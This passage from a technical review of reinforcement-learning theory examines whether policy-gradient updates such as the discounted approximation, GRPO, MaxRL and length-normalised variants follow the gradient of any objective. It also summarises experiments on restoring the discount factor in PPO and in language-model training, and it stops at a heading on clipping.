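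Differences in training length may explain much of the disagreement. Hou trained for 80 steps of 32 questions, less than half of one pass through the 6,400 training questions. In the MaxRL paper's own GSM8K experiment, with a 360-million-parameter model, GRPO and RLOO improved faster at first and peaked after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL overtook them only after about 30 passes and reached a higher peak.

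Extra weight on hard prompts also did better in Bay and Yearick's simulation, which gave each of 6,000 prompts its own parameter and trained them for 150 steps. GRPO raised the average success rate on the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start to 0.99, compared with 0.88 for Dr. GRPO. Separate parameters rule out trade-offs between prompts, so the simulation can show differences in speed but not in the final optimum. Part of GRPO's lead may also come from larger steps, because the standard deviation of binary rewards is at most 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every update unless a lower learning rate compensates.

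MaxRL's advantage when many attempts are allowed comes partly from its objective. The gradient of $\log p$ is a weighted sum of the gradients of the chance of success within $k$ attempts, with weight $1/k$, so MaxRL trains directly for success over many attempts, where it gains most. Its gains in single-attempt accuracy are harder to explain by its objective, because single-attempt accuracy is RLOO's objective. Yet on GSM8K and the mazes, RLOO finished with lower single-attempt accuracy than MaxRL, so following the gradient of the stated objective did not produce the best score on it.

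## The view that some updates are the gradient of no objective

With binary rewards, GRPO follows the gradient of an explicit function, though not the stated objective. Researchers spent several years looking for such a function for the discounted approximation, until a proof showed that in general none exists. In 2026 researchers found the same for several updates used to train language models. The proofs are short and hard to dispute. It is less clear how much they matter, because an update can improve the policy at every step without being the gradient of any function, and one that is a gradient can still lead to the worst available policy.

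### The question Thomas left open

Thomas had a candidate for the missing objective. The discounted approximation weights a state by how often the agent visits it, however late in the episode. That suggests averaging the discounted values over $\bar d(s)$, the fraction of time that the agent spends in state $s$ in the long run:

$$\bar J(\theta) = (1-\gamma)\sum_s \bar d(s)\,V_\gamma(s).$$

This objective is equivalent to the average reward per step. If the agent starts in a state drawn from $\bar d$, its state at every later step has the same distribution. Each reward then has the same mean $\bar r$, and the expected discounted sum is $\bar r/(1-\gamma)$, so the discount factor doesn't affect how policies rank.

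However, both $\bar d$ and $V_\gamma$ depend on the policy, and the update accounts only for the change in $V_\gamma$. Thomas therefore needed an extra condition to prove that the update matches the gradient of the average reward. His proof concerns natural gradients, which measure the size of a step by the change in the policy instead of the change in the parameters. In the first version of their paper, Nota and Thomas describe the condition as a policy that has no effect on the state distribution, and call it impractically restrictive. A walking robot, for example, doesn't meet the condition because its policy affects which states it reaches.

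The candidate is also useless for tasks that end. Once an episode is over, the agent stays in the terminal state forever, so $\bar d$ puts all its weight on that state and $\bar J$ is zero for every policy. The question remained unanswered for these tasks, which include games and language-model responses.

Thomas described a simple way to follow $\nabla J_\gamma$ exactly. After every step, the agent ends the episode with probability $1-\gamma$, and it does not discount the rewards it has collected. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this keeps at most 100 steps per episode on average, so it discards most of a long episode.

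### The mixed-derivative test

Nota and Thomas settled the question for episodic tasks with a standard test from calculus. If an update $F = (F_1, F_2)$ is the gradient of some function, then $F_1$ is that function's derivative with respect to $\theta_1$ and $F_2$ its derivative with respect to $\theta_2$. The order of differentiation does not matter, so

$$\frac{\partial F_2}{\partial\theta_1} = \frac{\partial F_1}{\partial\theta_2}.$$

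A smooth update that violates this equation at some point is not the gradient of any function near that point.

Their example is the task from the first section, in which the agent needs two correct choices in a row. With $p_1 = \sigma(\theta_1)$ and $p_2 = \sigma(\theta_2)$, the discounted approximation is

$$F_\gamma = \big(\gamma\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2),\;\; \sigma(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2)\big).$$

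Differentiating the second component with respect to $\theta_1$ gives $\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2)$, while differentiating the first with respect to $\theta_2$ gives $\gamma$ times that product. The difference, $(1-\gamma)\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2)$, is positive at every $\theta$ when $\gamma < 1$, so the update has no potential, even on a small region. The asymmetry comes from the omitted effect on state visits. Raising $\theta_1$ brings the agent to the second choice more often, which enlarges the update to $\theta_2$ in full proportion. Raising $\theta_2$ makes the second state more valuable, but the resulting increase in the update to $\theta_1$ is scaled by $\gamma$.

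Adding up the update around a closed loop in parameter space also shows the failure. For each small step around the loop, the change in each parameter is multiplied by the matching component of the update, and the products are added together. If the update were a gradient, the sum along any path would equal the rise in the function, so the sum around a closed loop would be zero. The table gives this sum at $\gamma = 0.9$ for the loop on which both probabilities run between 0.1 and 0.9.

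| Side of the loop | Change in $J$ | Sum of $F_\gamma$ along the side |
|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ rises, $p_2 = 0.1$ | 0.08 | 0.072 |
| $p_2$ rises, $p_1 = 0.9$ | 0.72 | 0.720 |
| $p_1$ falls, $p_2 = 0.9$ | −0.72 | −0.648 |
| $p_2$ falls, $p_1 = 0.1$ | −0.08 | −0.080 |
| Whole loop | 0 | 0.064 |

An agent that follows the update never travels round this loop because, as the first section showed, $F_\gamma$ climbs $J$ everywhere in this task and leads to the best policy. In fact, the update comes very close to having a potential, since

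$$F_\gamma = p_1p_2\,\nabla\big(\gamma\log p_1 + \log p_2\big).$$

At every point, the update points in the direction of steepest increase of the function in brackets and differs from that function's gradient only in length. With two parameters, a rescaling that turns the update into a gradient always exists near any point where the update is not zero, but with three or more parameters there is usually none.

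Rescaling an update can also leave it without a potential. Most code averages the update over the time steps in a batch instead of summing over episodes, which for large batches divides the expected update by the mean episode length. In the two-choice task, that length is $1+p_1$. After this division, even the undiscounted update with $\gamma = 1$ fails the mixed-derivative test, though it still points along $\nabla J$. So an update can fail the test without pointing in a bad direction.

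### Exact updates that reach the worst policy

A second, more troubling example from Nota and Thomas concerns where training ends. The agent chooses twice between actions $a_1$ and $a_2$, and a single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$ that it picks $a_1$ on each choice.

| | $a_1$ | $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| First choice: immediate reward | 1 | −1 |
| Second choice: immediate reward | −2 | 2 |
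| Second choice: reward one step later | 100 | −100 |

Set $\gamma = 0$, so that the agent values only immediate rewards. The discounted objective is then $J_0 = 2p-1$, and the undiscounted one is $J = 198p - 99$. Both are highest at $p = 1$. The discounted approximation adds up the gradients of the immediate rewards at each choice, which are $2p(1-p)$ at the first and $-4p(1-p)$ at the second. The total is

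$$F_0(\theta) = -2p(1-p),$$

which is negative at every $\theta$. If the step sizes add up to infinity, $p$ tends to 0 and the two returns tend to $-1$ and $-99$. No policy can do worse on either objective. Sampling noise and a poor critic play no part in this, because the updates are exact.

Ordinary short-sightedness is less harmful. In a companion example, the agent chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 two steps later, with $\gamma = 1/2$. The update leads it to take the smaller reward, which is the worst choice for $J$ but the best for $J_\gamma$. In the shared-parameter task, the agent fails on both objectives. The gradient of $J_0$ would give the second choice no weight, and the gradient of $J$ would include the later reward of 100. The discounted approximation gives the second choice full weight but counts only its immediate reward.

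Since this task has one parameter, the update has a potential, $-2p$, which equals the expected sum of the first two rewards up to a constant. The update maximises this potential. In the two-choice task, by contrast, the update had no potential but reached the best possible outcome. Whether an update has a potential therefore doesn't determine whether it leads to a good outcome.

A discount factor of 0 is extreme, but Nota and Thomas point out that long tasks allow similar examples at 0.99 and above. For example, we can move the second choice to step 100 and its reward of $\pm100$ to 500 steps after that. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the late reward is worth only $\pm0.66$ when the agent makes the second choice, too little to outweigh the immediate $\mp2$. The update is then about $-0.69\,p(1-p)$, so $p$ again tends to 0, although $J_\gamma$ increases with $p$ at a rate of 1.02 and $J$ at a rate of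 198.

The failure depends on the shared parameter. With a separate parameter for each choice, the agent in the original task would learn to take $a_1$ first and $a_2$ second, which is optimal for $J_0$, as expected from the tabular results of Wang and colleagues. Neural networks normally share parameters between states, and an agent that cannot tell two states apart has to treat them alike. The example does not show how often real tasks combine sharing with such a conflict of rewards, which is an empirical question.

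### Eight algorithms and a narrower theorem

Nota and Thomas also examined what the designers of all eight policy-gradient algorithms in Stable-Baselines had claimed about their updates. They included all eight to avoid hand-picking targets, and read each paper's theory and pseudocode alongside several implementations. Only one of the papers draws attention to the missing outer factor.

They found two false claims about gradients. In the A3C paper, Mnih and colleagues wrote that $R_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is an unbiased estimate of $\nabla\mathbb{E}[R_t]$, where $R_t$ is the discounted return from step $t$. The paper on ACKTR, a variant of A3C that approximates the natural gradient, presented the discounted approximation as the exact gradient of the discounted return. In the SAC paper, Haarnoja and colleagues acknowledged that such updates usually do not optimise the discounted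 objective, but wrote that they optimise the average reward instead. They cited Thomas, whose proof covers only a special case. The paper on ACER, a version of A3C that reuses old data, stated that several quantities can replace the advantage "without introducing bias". That is correct if it means no bias beyond that already in the discounted advantage, but few readers would take it that way.

The first version of the paper concluded that most policy-gradient algorithms, including the leading ones, do not follow the gradient of any function. In October 2026 Nota and Thomas published a revision that keeps the examples but narrows this claim. The theorem now shows that the expected update summed over an episode, with data from the current policy and exact action values, is not always a gradient, though it is in some tasks, such as those where every episode lasts a single step. The revision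 also counts two false gradient claims instead of three, because it now treats SAC's claim as an overstatement.

The theorem does not apply to natural gradients, data replayed from earlier policies, updates with entropy terms or surrogate objectives for a fixed batch. Each of the eight algorithms, in its usual form, has at least one of these features. A3C normally includes an entropy bonus; ACKTR uses natural gradients; ACER, DDPG, TD3 and SAC replay old data; and TRPO and PPO maximise surrogate objectives. The original conclusion therefore went too far as a statement about complete algorithms.

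An update that the theorem doesn't cover can still lack a potential, as the entropy bonus in the loss did in the example with actions A and B. PPO's surrogate has a gradient for each batch, but the surrogate changes with each batch. On the first step after sampling, with exact advantages and the usual omission of $\gamma^t$, the expected gradient of the surrogate is $F_\gamma$. An agent that took one small step per batch would therefore follow $F_\gamma$ on average, even though each step followed the gradient of some function.

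### Dividing by length

Discounting is not the only source of such updates. Schwab studied agents that attempt each request only once, for example because the web page they act on has changed by the time they could try again. Some recent algorithms for this setting subtract the batch's average reward from each attempt's reward and divide the attempt's contribution by its number of steps $T$. Apart from a constant factor, the expected update is

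$$F = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{R-J}{T}\,\nabla\log p_\theta\Big],$$

where $R$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $J$ is the success rate and $p_\theta$ is the probability of the whole attempt.

In Schwab's main example, an attempt has three possible outcomes, and the policy is a softmax with one parameter per outcome. The success rate is 0.9.

| Outcome | Probability | Steps | $(R-J)/T$ | Update to its parameter |
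|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.1 | 100 | −0.009 | −0.0019 |
| Short success | 0.1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.0090 |
| Long success | 0.8 | 100 | 0.001 | −0.0071 |

The short success's large weight raises the average weight to 0.0099. The long success's weight is below this average, so its parameter decreases, and by more than the failure's does. After a small step, the short success is more likely, failure is slightly more likely, and the long success is less likely. The exact expected update therefore lowers the success rate it is supposed to raise.

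With these probabilities, the reversal happens only if the long attempts have more than about 33 times as many steps as the short one. If every success had one length and every failure another, the update would always be an ascent direction. Schwab checked 1,176 policies spread evenly over the possible probabilities. The update lowered success for none of them when the long attempts had 10 times as many steps, and for 13 per cent when they had 100 times as many.

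The update in this example has no potential either. A potential would exist only if the gradients of the success rate and of the average of $1/T$ were parallel everywhere. If the algorithm instead subtracts the length-weighted success rate, $\mathbb{E}[R/T]/\mathbb{E}[1/T]$, in place of $J$, the update becomes a positive multiple of the weighted rate's gradient, so it has a definite target, though not the success rate itself. Without the division by length, the choice of baseline would affect only the noise in the update.

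Schwab then followed training for longer in a constructed task with nine parameters, small enough to compute every expected return exactly. At the start, the length-normalised update pointed away from the true gradient, with a cosine of $-0.15$. Schwab scaled the two updates to the same initial size and averaged over 32 runs.

| Average return after | Unnormalised update | Length-normalised update |
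|---|---|---|
| 0 attempts | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| 512 attempts | 0.876 | 0.851 |
| 8,192 attempts | 0.955 | 0.971 |

The length-normalised update did worse at first but finished ahead. The same happened at half and double the step size. The shortest path in this task always earns the full reward, so a bias towards short successes probably helped later. On another task, the update could finish behind. Even so, the direction of the first steps was a poor guide to the outcome here.

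### Rewards with more than two levels

Group-based algorithms have a potential under right-or-wrong rewards because the weight on each prompt depends only on its success rate. But many tasks have no checker, so designers use a second language model to score each response, often from 1 to 10. Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) showed in *ODRPO* that GRPO and MaxRL can lose their potentials with such scores.

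Their example has three possible rewards, 1, 2 and 3, and groups of two responses. Dividing by the standard deviation turns any two different rewards into advantages of $+1$ and $-1$, however far apart they are. Suppose the policy moves gradually from always earning 1 to always earning 2. When it earns 2 with probability $q$, a response that earns 2 has an average advantage of $1-q$, and one that earns 1 has $-q$. The gap is always 1, so the update adds up to 1 over the whole move. Moving from 2 to 3 also gives 1, and so does moving directly from 1 to 3. If the update were the gradient of an objective, the direct move would have to give 2, the sum of the two smaller moves.

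For MaxRL, which divides by the mean, the three moves give $1/3$, $1/5$ and $1/2$. The first two make up the detour through 2 and add up to $8/15$, slightly more than the direct route's $1/2$. Patel and colleagues reached the same conclusion by comparing mixed derivatives, which differ by 2 for GRPO and by $1/15$ for MaxRL. By their measure, the violation shrinks in larger groups but does not vanish.

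Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *SoftmaxGRPO*, found the same problem in an algorithm that weights each response in proportion to $e^{R/\tau}$. With two responses per group and three reward levels, its update is not a gradient. As groups grow, the update approaches the gradient of $\log\mathbb{E}[e^{R/\tau}]$. MaxRL's update likewise approaches the gradient of the logarithm of the mean reward. GRPO's limit for one prompt is $\nabla\mu/s$, where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward. With three or more reward levels, policies with the same $\mu$ can have different $s$, so in general this limit is still not the gradient of any objective. It points in exactly the same direction as the gradient of the expected reward on that prompt, so here too only the length of the step keeps it from being a gradient. When prompts share parameters, $1/s$ sets their relative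 weights, which can cause problems, as it did with binary rewards.

As a remedy, Patel and colleagues proposed replacing a mark from 1 to 10 with a series of yes-or-no questions: is the mark at least 2, at least 3, and so on. They compute a separate advantage for each question and add up the advantages. For large groups, the GRPO version maximises the sum of $\arcsin\sqrt{P_m}$ over the questions, up to a constant factor, where $P_m$ is each question's pass rate.

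Patel and colleagues trained models of 4 and 7 billion parameters with marks from a larger model and tested them on three benchmarks. Across four combinations of model and base algorithm, their best variant raised the average score by between 0.6 and 1.5 percentage points. It is doubtful that the potential caused this improvement, because the variant weights the questions by their position relative to the group's median mark, and Patel and colleagues note that such weights remove the potential again. Rescaling advantages across the batch, which they did in all their experiments, also removes it. A variant whose weights would preserve the potential without the rescaling had a slightly lower average in all four cases. Splitting the mark also limits the effect of a single erratic mark, which may better explain the improvement.

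### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike. To counter this, some designers reward a response for differing from the others in its group. The group mean is then no longer a valid baseline, because a baseline must not depend on the sampled response, and each response now affects the others' rewards and therefore their mean.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, worked out what happens. Let $\mathrm{own}(y)$ be the reward that response $y$ can expect for itself and $\mathrm{ext}(y)$ the total that the other $G-1$ responses can expect when $y$ is in their group. Up to a constant factor, the expected update is

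$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(\mathrm{own}(y) + \alpha\,\mathrm{ext}(y)\big)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

The gradient of the group's average reward has $\alpha = 1$. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation has $\alpha = -1/(G-1)$, so it penalises a response for raising the rewards of the others.

Whether GRPO's update is the gradient of some function depends on the reward. Suppose each response earns a bonus for every other response that gives a different answer. This bonus is symmetric because both members of a pair gain equally, and GRPO then maximises a definite function. That function combines expected quality with diversity, but it gives diversity no weight in groups of two, a third of the intended weight in groups of four and three sevenths in groups of eight.

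Other designers multiply quality by distance, so that a better response gains more reward from the same distance. Such a reward has a symmetric part and a part that only transfers reward from one response to another. The transfers cancel in the group's total and are absent from the true gradient, but they remain in GRPO's update. With three or more possible answers, they generally prevent that update from being the gradient of any objective.

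Gao and colleagues tested both kinds of reward on Qwen3.5-9B. For the symmetric kind, they used survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA, on which the model should match the distribution of a country's answers. According to the theory, GRPO with two samples per question will settle on the most common answer. Training with two samples raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, while training with eight lowered it to 0.18. The corrected algorithm, Team-GRPO, credits each response with its effect on the whole group and reached 0.08 with either group size.

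For the quality-times-distance reward they used NoveltyBench, which counts distinct answers among ten samples and also scores the usefulness of the set.

| | Distinct answers | Usefulness of the set | Quality of one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 2 | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
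| Team-GRPO, groups of 8 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

In groups of two, GRPO gives equally good responses an advantage of zero whether or not they differ, so it trains only for quality. The damage resembles that in the survey task, where the update is the gradient of an objective. In both tasks, the negative weight on the other responses' rewards causes the damage.

### Convergence without a potential

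The critic in most of these algorithms learns by a rule that is not a gradient. TD(0), the simplest form of temporal-difference learning, moves the estimate $V(s_t)$ in proportion to $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. If an agent cycles through three states A, B and C and keeps a separate estimate for each, the update to $V(A)$ depends on $V(B)$, because B comes next, but the update to $V(B)$ depends on $V(C)$ and not on $V(A)$. The derivative of the average update to $V(A)$ with respect to $V(B)$ is therefore $\gamma/3$, while the derivative of the average update to $V(B)$ with respect to $V(A)$ is 0. The two would have to be equal if the average update were the gradient of some function, so no such function exists.

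The estimates still converge to the correct values. Let $e_A$, $e_B$ and $e_C$ be their errors. The expected update changes $e_A$ in proportion to $\gamma e_B - e_A$, and the other two errors in the same way. Since $\gamma < 1$, the sum of the squared errors falls with every small enough step. A convergence proof needs a measure that improves at every step, but the update need not be the gradient of that measure.

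In larger problems the critic cannot keep a separate estimate for every state, so it may use a weighted sum of fixed features instead. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1997 that TD(0) still converges to a unique solution in this case if it learns from states the agent visits under its current policy, given standard conditions on the features and step sizes. The error of that solution is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the smallest error the features allow. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is a factor of 100, so the guarantee can be loose. It also does not extend to neural networks, where temporal-difference learning can diverge.

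Nota and Thomas raise TD(0) themselves, and they built the shared-parameter task to find out whether the discounted approximation has a comparable guarantee. The task is a counterexample to any general guarantee that the final policy will be better than the worst one. Narrower guarantees are still possible. Tabular policies reach the optimum of $J_\gamma$ under the conditions that Wang and colleagues give, and Nota obtained convergence for $J$ by letting $\gamma$ approach 1 during training. Neither result covers a deep network with a fixed discount factor. Nota and Thomas acknowledge that algorithms without the outer factor work well in practice, and they consider it an open question why, especially in episodic tasks.

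## Whether the missing discount factor changes what agents learn

If the discounted approximation is only a slightly inaccurate gradient, restoring the outer factor $\gamma^t$ should change little when $\gamma$ is close to 1. In Nota and Thomas's counterexamples, the difference can be as large as the gap between the best policy and the worst. When several groups restored the theoretically correct factor, it often made agents worse on common benchmarks. The clearest damage from leaving it out comes from tasks that researchers designed so that late rewards conflict with early ones.

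### Three discount factors

*A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2022) separates three quantities that most papers call $\gamma$. One defines the objective, $\gamma_C$ defines the values the critic learns, and $\gamma_A$ sets the weight $\gamma_A^t$ on the policy's update at step $t$. Practitioners usually choose $\gamma_C < 1$ and $\gamma_A = 1$, so the bias comes from the critic if the true objective is undiscounted, and from the missing discount on the policy's updates if it is discounted.

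They studied both cases with PPO on robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Episodes lasted at most 1000 steps. Each curve is the average of 30 runs, with learning rates tuned separately for each curve.

For the undiscounted goal, they tested five values of $\gamma_C$ from 0.95 to 1 on six robot tasks. The best value was always below 1, and $\gamma_C = 1$ usually hurt performance. The standard explanation is noise, so they trained the critic with TD(0), whose targets are much less noisy than full returns. Values below 1 still worked better. They then gave the critic extra sampled transitions from every state. These significantly lowered performance in four of the six tasks at $\gamma_C = 1$, but mostly did no harm at 0.99. The extra transitions lead to states on which the critic has not trained, so this suggests that an undiscounted critic generalises less well.

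A further experiment replaced discounting with a fixed horizon, so that the critic predicted the undiscounted sum of the next $H$ rewards. When the network learned only the horizons up to $H$, the best $H$ was usually shorter than the episode. But when it always learned all horizons up to 1024 and the agent used one of them, the longest was almost always among the best. The short horizon therefore helped by changing what the network's shared layers had to learn. This benefit is missing from the approximation view, in which discounting only trades bias against variance.

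### Putting the factor back

Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with DisPPO, which multiplies the surrogate objective at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. They tested both on 12 combinations of a robot (the four-legged Ant or HalfCheetah) and a discount factor. Ordinary PPO did better in 8 of the 12, even though they scored both algorithms on the discounted return.

The factor can hurt because, as Thomas had pointed out, it nearly silences data from late in an episode. Suppose every step is equally noisy. Averaging a long episode with weights $\gamma^t$ then gives the same precision as a plain average over

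$$\frac{\big(\sum_t \gamma^t\big)^2}{\sum_t \gamma^{2t}} = \frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

steps. This is 199 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ and only 19 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Each of their batches held 2048 steps, or about two full episodes, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ DisPPO had the equivalent of roughly 40 steps from which to improve its policy.

Late data could help the policy directly or help the network learn useful features. To tell these apart, Zhang and colleagues built AuxPPO, a network with two policy outputs on the same hidden layers. The first output is used to choose actions and is trained with the weights $\gamma^t$, as in DisPPO. The second is trained with the remaining weights, $1-\gamma^t$, and is never used to choose actions. Late data can then influence the agent's behaviour only through the shared layers.

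AuxPPO improved on DisPPO in all 8 tasks where ordinary PPO had won, and by the end of training it roughly matched ordinary PPO in 5 of them. On Ant with discount factors of 0.95 or lower, the improvement was unclear, perhaps because the output that chose actions learned so slowly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that PPO's advantage comes mainly from better features. That fits the results in the five tasks where AuxPPO caught up, but in the other three, data from late in episodes may also have helped PPO by training its policy directly.

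They then made the late data misleading by reversing the sign of every reward after $\gamma^t$ fell below 0.05, at about step 300 for $\gamma = 0.99$. Rewards that late hardly affect the discounted return. Ordinary PPO did much worse than DisPPO and AuxPPO in 10 of the 12 tasks. So a failure similar to the one Nota and Thomas derived for one shared parameter occurs in neural networks, at least when the rewards are designed to create the conflict.

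### Averaging the factor over visits

Che, Vasan and Mahmood (2023), in *Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods*, looked for a correction that would keep the data from late time steps. Their motivating example is a task on which an agent trained with the usual update learns nothing. The agent alternates forever between two states, always starting in the first. One action earns 1 in the first state and $-1$ in the second, and the other earns $-1$ in the first and 1 in the second. A single parameter sets the probability $p$ of the first action in both states. The action values in the two states are opposites and the agent visits both equally often, so the expected update is zero for every policy. But the discounted return is $(2p-1)/(1+\gamma)$, which is highest at $p = 1$.

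In tests with exact action values and discount factors from 0.3 to 0.9, the uncorrected agent kept its initial policy, while agents with a correction learned the better action. But every policy in this task earns an average reward of zero per step, so a zero update is correct if the goal is to maximise average reward. The example is evidence against the update only if early rewards should matter more than later ones.

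Their correction replaces $\gamma^t$ with its average over all the agent's visits to a state. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and the agent is in the same state at steps 10 and 300. DisPPO weights the two visits by 0.90 and 0.05, whereas the averaged factor weights both by 0.48. Che and colleagues proved that, up to a constant, the exact average equals the state's discounted visit frequency divided by its undiscounted one. Weighting by the exact average therefore gives the true gradient of $J_\gamma$, with less variance than weighting by $\gamma^t$.

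Since exact states rarely recur in large tasks, they trained an extra network to predict $\gamma^t$ from the state and used its prediction as the weight. This works only if the state does not reveal the time. Zhang and colleagues included the time step in the agent's observations, so the extra network could reproduce $\gamma^t$, including its near-zero weights late in an episode.

On four MuJoCo robots, with ten seeds each, PPO with the plain $\gamma^t$ performed worse than ordinary PPO by the end of training, while PPO with the averaged factor matched ordinary PPO. The averaged factor had a clear advantage on two other tasks, Point Mass (steering a point to a target) and Mountain Car (driving an underpowered car up a hill). Che and colleagues suspected that omitting the discount factor causes more bias on these two tasks. As a rough indicator of that bias, they measured the largest gap,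 over states, between how often episodes start in a state and how often the agent visits it.

| Task | Gap between starting and visited states | Averaged factor compared with ordinary PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.06 | About equal |
| Walker | 0.06 | About equal |
| HalfCheetah | 0.10 | About equal |
| Point Mass | 0.27 | Better |
| Swimmer | 0.28 | About equal |
| Mountain Car | 0.56 | Better |

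Swimmer does not fit the pattern, and bias may not explain the gain on Point Mass. The reported Point Mass score is the undiscounted return, for which the uncorrected update already weights the time steps correctly. The tuned $\gamma$ was also 0.995 for the averaged version and 0.99 for the other two, so a longer horizon may account for some of the gain. The evidence from Mountain Car is stronger, because all three versions used 0.995 and the averaged factor also improved the discounted return.

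With a simpler actor-critic algorithm, the averaged factor sped up learning on Mountain Car and on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, but made no difference on Acrobot. On a physical robot arm, both corrected versions of PPO learned slightly faster than standard PPO, though with only three runs each.

### When the omission does little harm

Pan, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Estimation Bias in Policy Gradients for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asked why the uncorrected update works as well as it does. They begin with a task in which it should fail. The agent needs one action in the first state and a different action in the second, but its network can barely tell the states apart. The uncorrected update then settles on a policy that earns a fraction

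$$\frac{4\gamma}{(1+\gamma)^2}$$

of the best return possible for such a network. Pan and colleagues describe this as a much worse result. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the loss is indeed 11 per cent, but it is 0.3 per cent at 0.9 and 0.0025 per cent at 0.99. At ordinary discount factors this example supports the approximation view.

For their experiments they stripped the algorithm down to plain gradient steps, complete observed returns, 200-step episodes and networks with 16 units per layer. On a pendulum-balancing task, the uncorrected version did much worse than the corrected one. Any one of three changes nearly closed the gap:

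- halving the learning rate;
- using RMSProp or Adam, which rescale each parameter's step;
- adding a KL penalty for moving away from the previous policy.

Omitting the discount factor severely harmed the plain algorithm on two of five MuJoCo tasks. On the other three, the corrected and uncorrected versions both soon got stuck at a local optimum, so their returns are little evidence of the omission's effect. Pan and colleagues therefore trained both versions from the same starting policy and measured how far apart the resulting policies were. Combining RMSProp with the KL penalty reduced this distance in all five tasks. Some reduction was to be expected, since the penalty keeps both versions near their starting policy.

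These changes make training more stable, but they don't remove the bias. Under exact updates, training stops at points where the expected update is zero. Lowering the learning rate doesn't move those points, nor does rescaling each component of the update by a positive number or penalising departures from the current policy.

Step size may explain much of the gap. Pan and colleagues define the discounted and undiscounted state weights without scaling them to the same total. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the weights over a 200-step episode add up to 87 with the discount factor and 200 without it. If the code follows the definitions, the uncorrected version took steps more than twice as large, which would explain why halving the learning rate restored its performance. Wang and colleagues, who did rescale the weights, also used plain gradient steps and found no comparable harm from omitting the factor.

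PPO normally uses Adam and limits how far the policy moves, so most practitioners already have these protections. But they are not enough when late rewards conflict with early ones. The PPO that failed on reversed rewards used Adam and stopped updating the policy once its KL divergence from the old policy reached 0.01.

### What the comparisons leave open

Theorists still disagree about whether leaving out the factor is a problem. *Policy Optimization Algorithms in a Unified Framework* (2025) calls implementations without it incorrect and derives versions that include it. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, keep the factor in their proofs but cite earlier experiments to say that leaving it out is not harmful. That claim is too strong as a general rule, given the reversed-reward results and Mountain Car.

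The experiments cover a narrow range of tasks. Most use small networks to control simulated robots, and a walking robot needs much the same movements at step 800 as at step 50. Data from late in an episode is therefore useful for learning early decisions, which favours leaving the factor out. Zhang and colleagues' test of the discounted goal includes only two robots. It leaves out three others because their episodes usually ended before the reversal took effect, and a fourth because its rewards were too large. None of these studies measures how often ordinary tasks contain the kind of conflict that makes the omission harmful.

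Tuning also limits the conclusions. Che and colleagues tried 900 combinations of settings, including the discount factor, for each algorithm on the MuJoCo tasks. On Ant, the search chose a discount factor of 0.97 for ordinary PPO and 0.99 for both corrected versions. The results therefore show how well each algorithm can do after a long search. The two theoretical views disagree about something closer to the effect of adding $\gamma^t$ to an existing agent and changing nothing else, which these results don't show.

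### Language models

The discrepancy mostly disappears in language-model training, where $\gamma$ is usually 1. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks use this value and that researchers rarely try others. According to *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025), the reason is that long responses should not lose reward for being long.

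With $\gamma < 1$ the factor would matter a great deal. Suppose a response has $T$ tokens, numbered from 0, and receives a single reward $R$ at the end. The usual update credits token $t$ with $\gamma^{T-1-t}R$. Restoring the outer factor multiplies this by $\gamma^t$, which gives

$$\gamma^t\,\gamma^{T-1-t}R = \gamma^{T-1}R$$

for every token. The true gradient of $J_\gamma$ therefore treats all tokens alike and simply pays less for longer responses. The usual update favours late tokens instead. In a 200-token response with $\gamma = 0.98$, it gives the last token the full reward and the first token 1.8 per cent of it.

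*Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) is one of the exceptions. It trains Gemma 2, an open model from Google, using PPO with $\gamma = 0.98$. Accuracy on GSM8K was 88.1 per cent, against 87.1 per cent with $\gamma = 1$. This comparison changes $\gamma$, so it does not test the outer factor.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, use discounting to shorten responses. They multiply the reward for a correct answer by $\gamma^K$, where $K$ is the number of reasoning tokens, and pass the result to GRPO as the reward for the whole response. Each token then shares the same discounted reward, as the true gradient requires, and there is no outer factor to drop, although GRPO's own reweighting still applies. On GSM8K, the average response of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model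 fell from 218 to 170 tokens, while accuracy stayed at 91.1 per cent. Accuracy stayed the same partly because Ayoub and colleagues considered only discount factors that had matched the undiscounted run's accuracy in training, and then chose the one with the shortest responses.

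## Whether clipping only limits the step or adds a signal of its own

Language-model training mostly avoids the missing discount factor, but it often uses clipping, which GRPO took from PPO. The surrogate objective is reliable only near the policy that collected the data, and clipping is supposed to keep the policy there but does not do so reliably. Researchers who trained models on rewards that contained no information found that clipping also changes the policy in a systematic way. If it only limited the step, it would affect how far each batch moves the policy but not what the agent eventually learns.

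### The clipped formula

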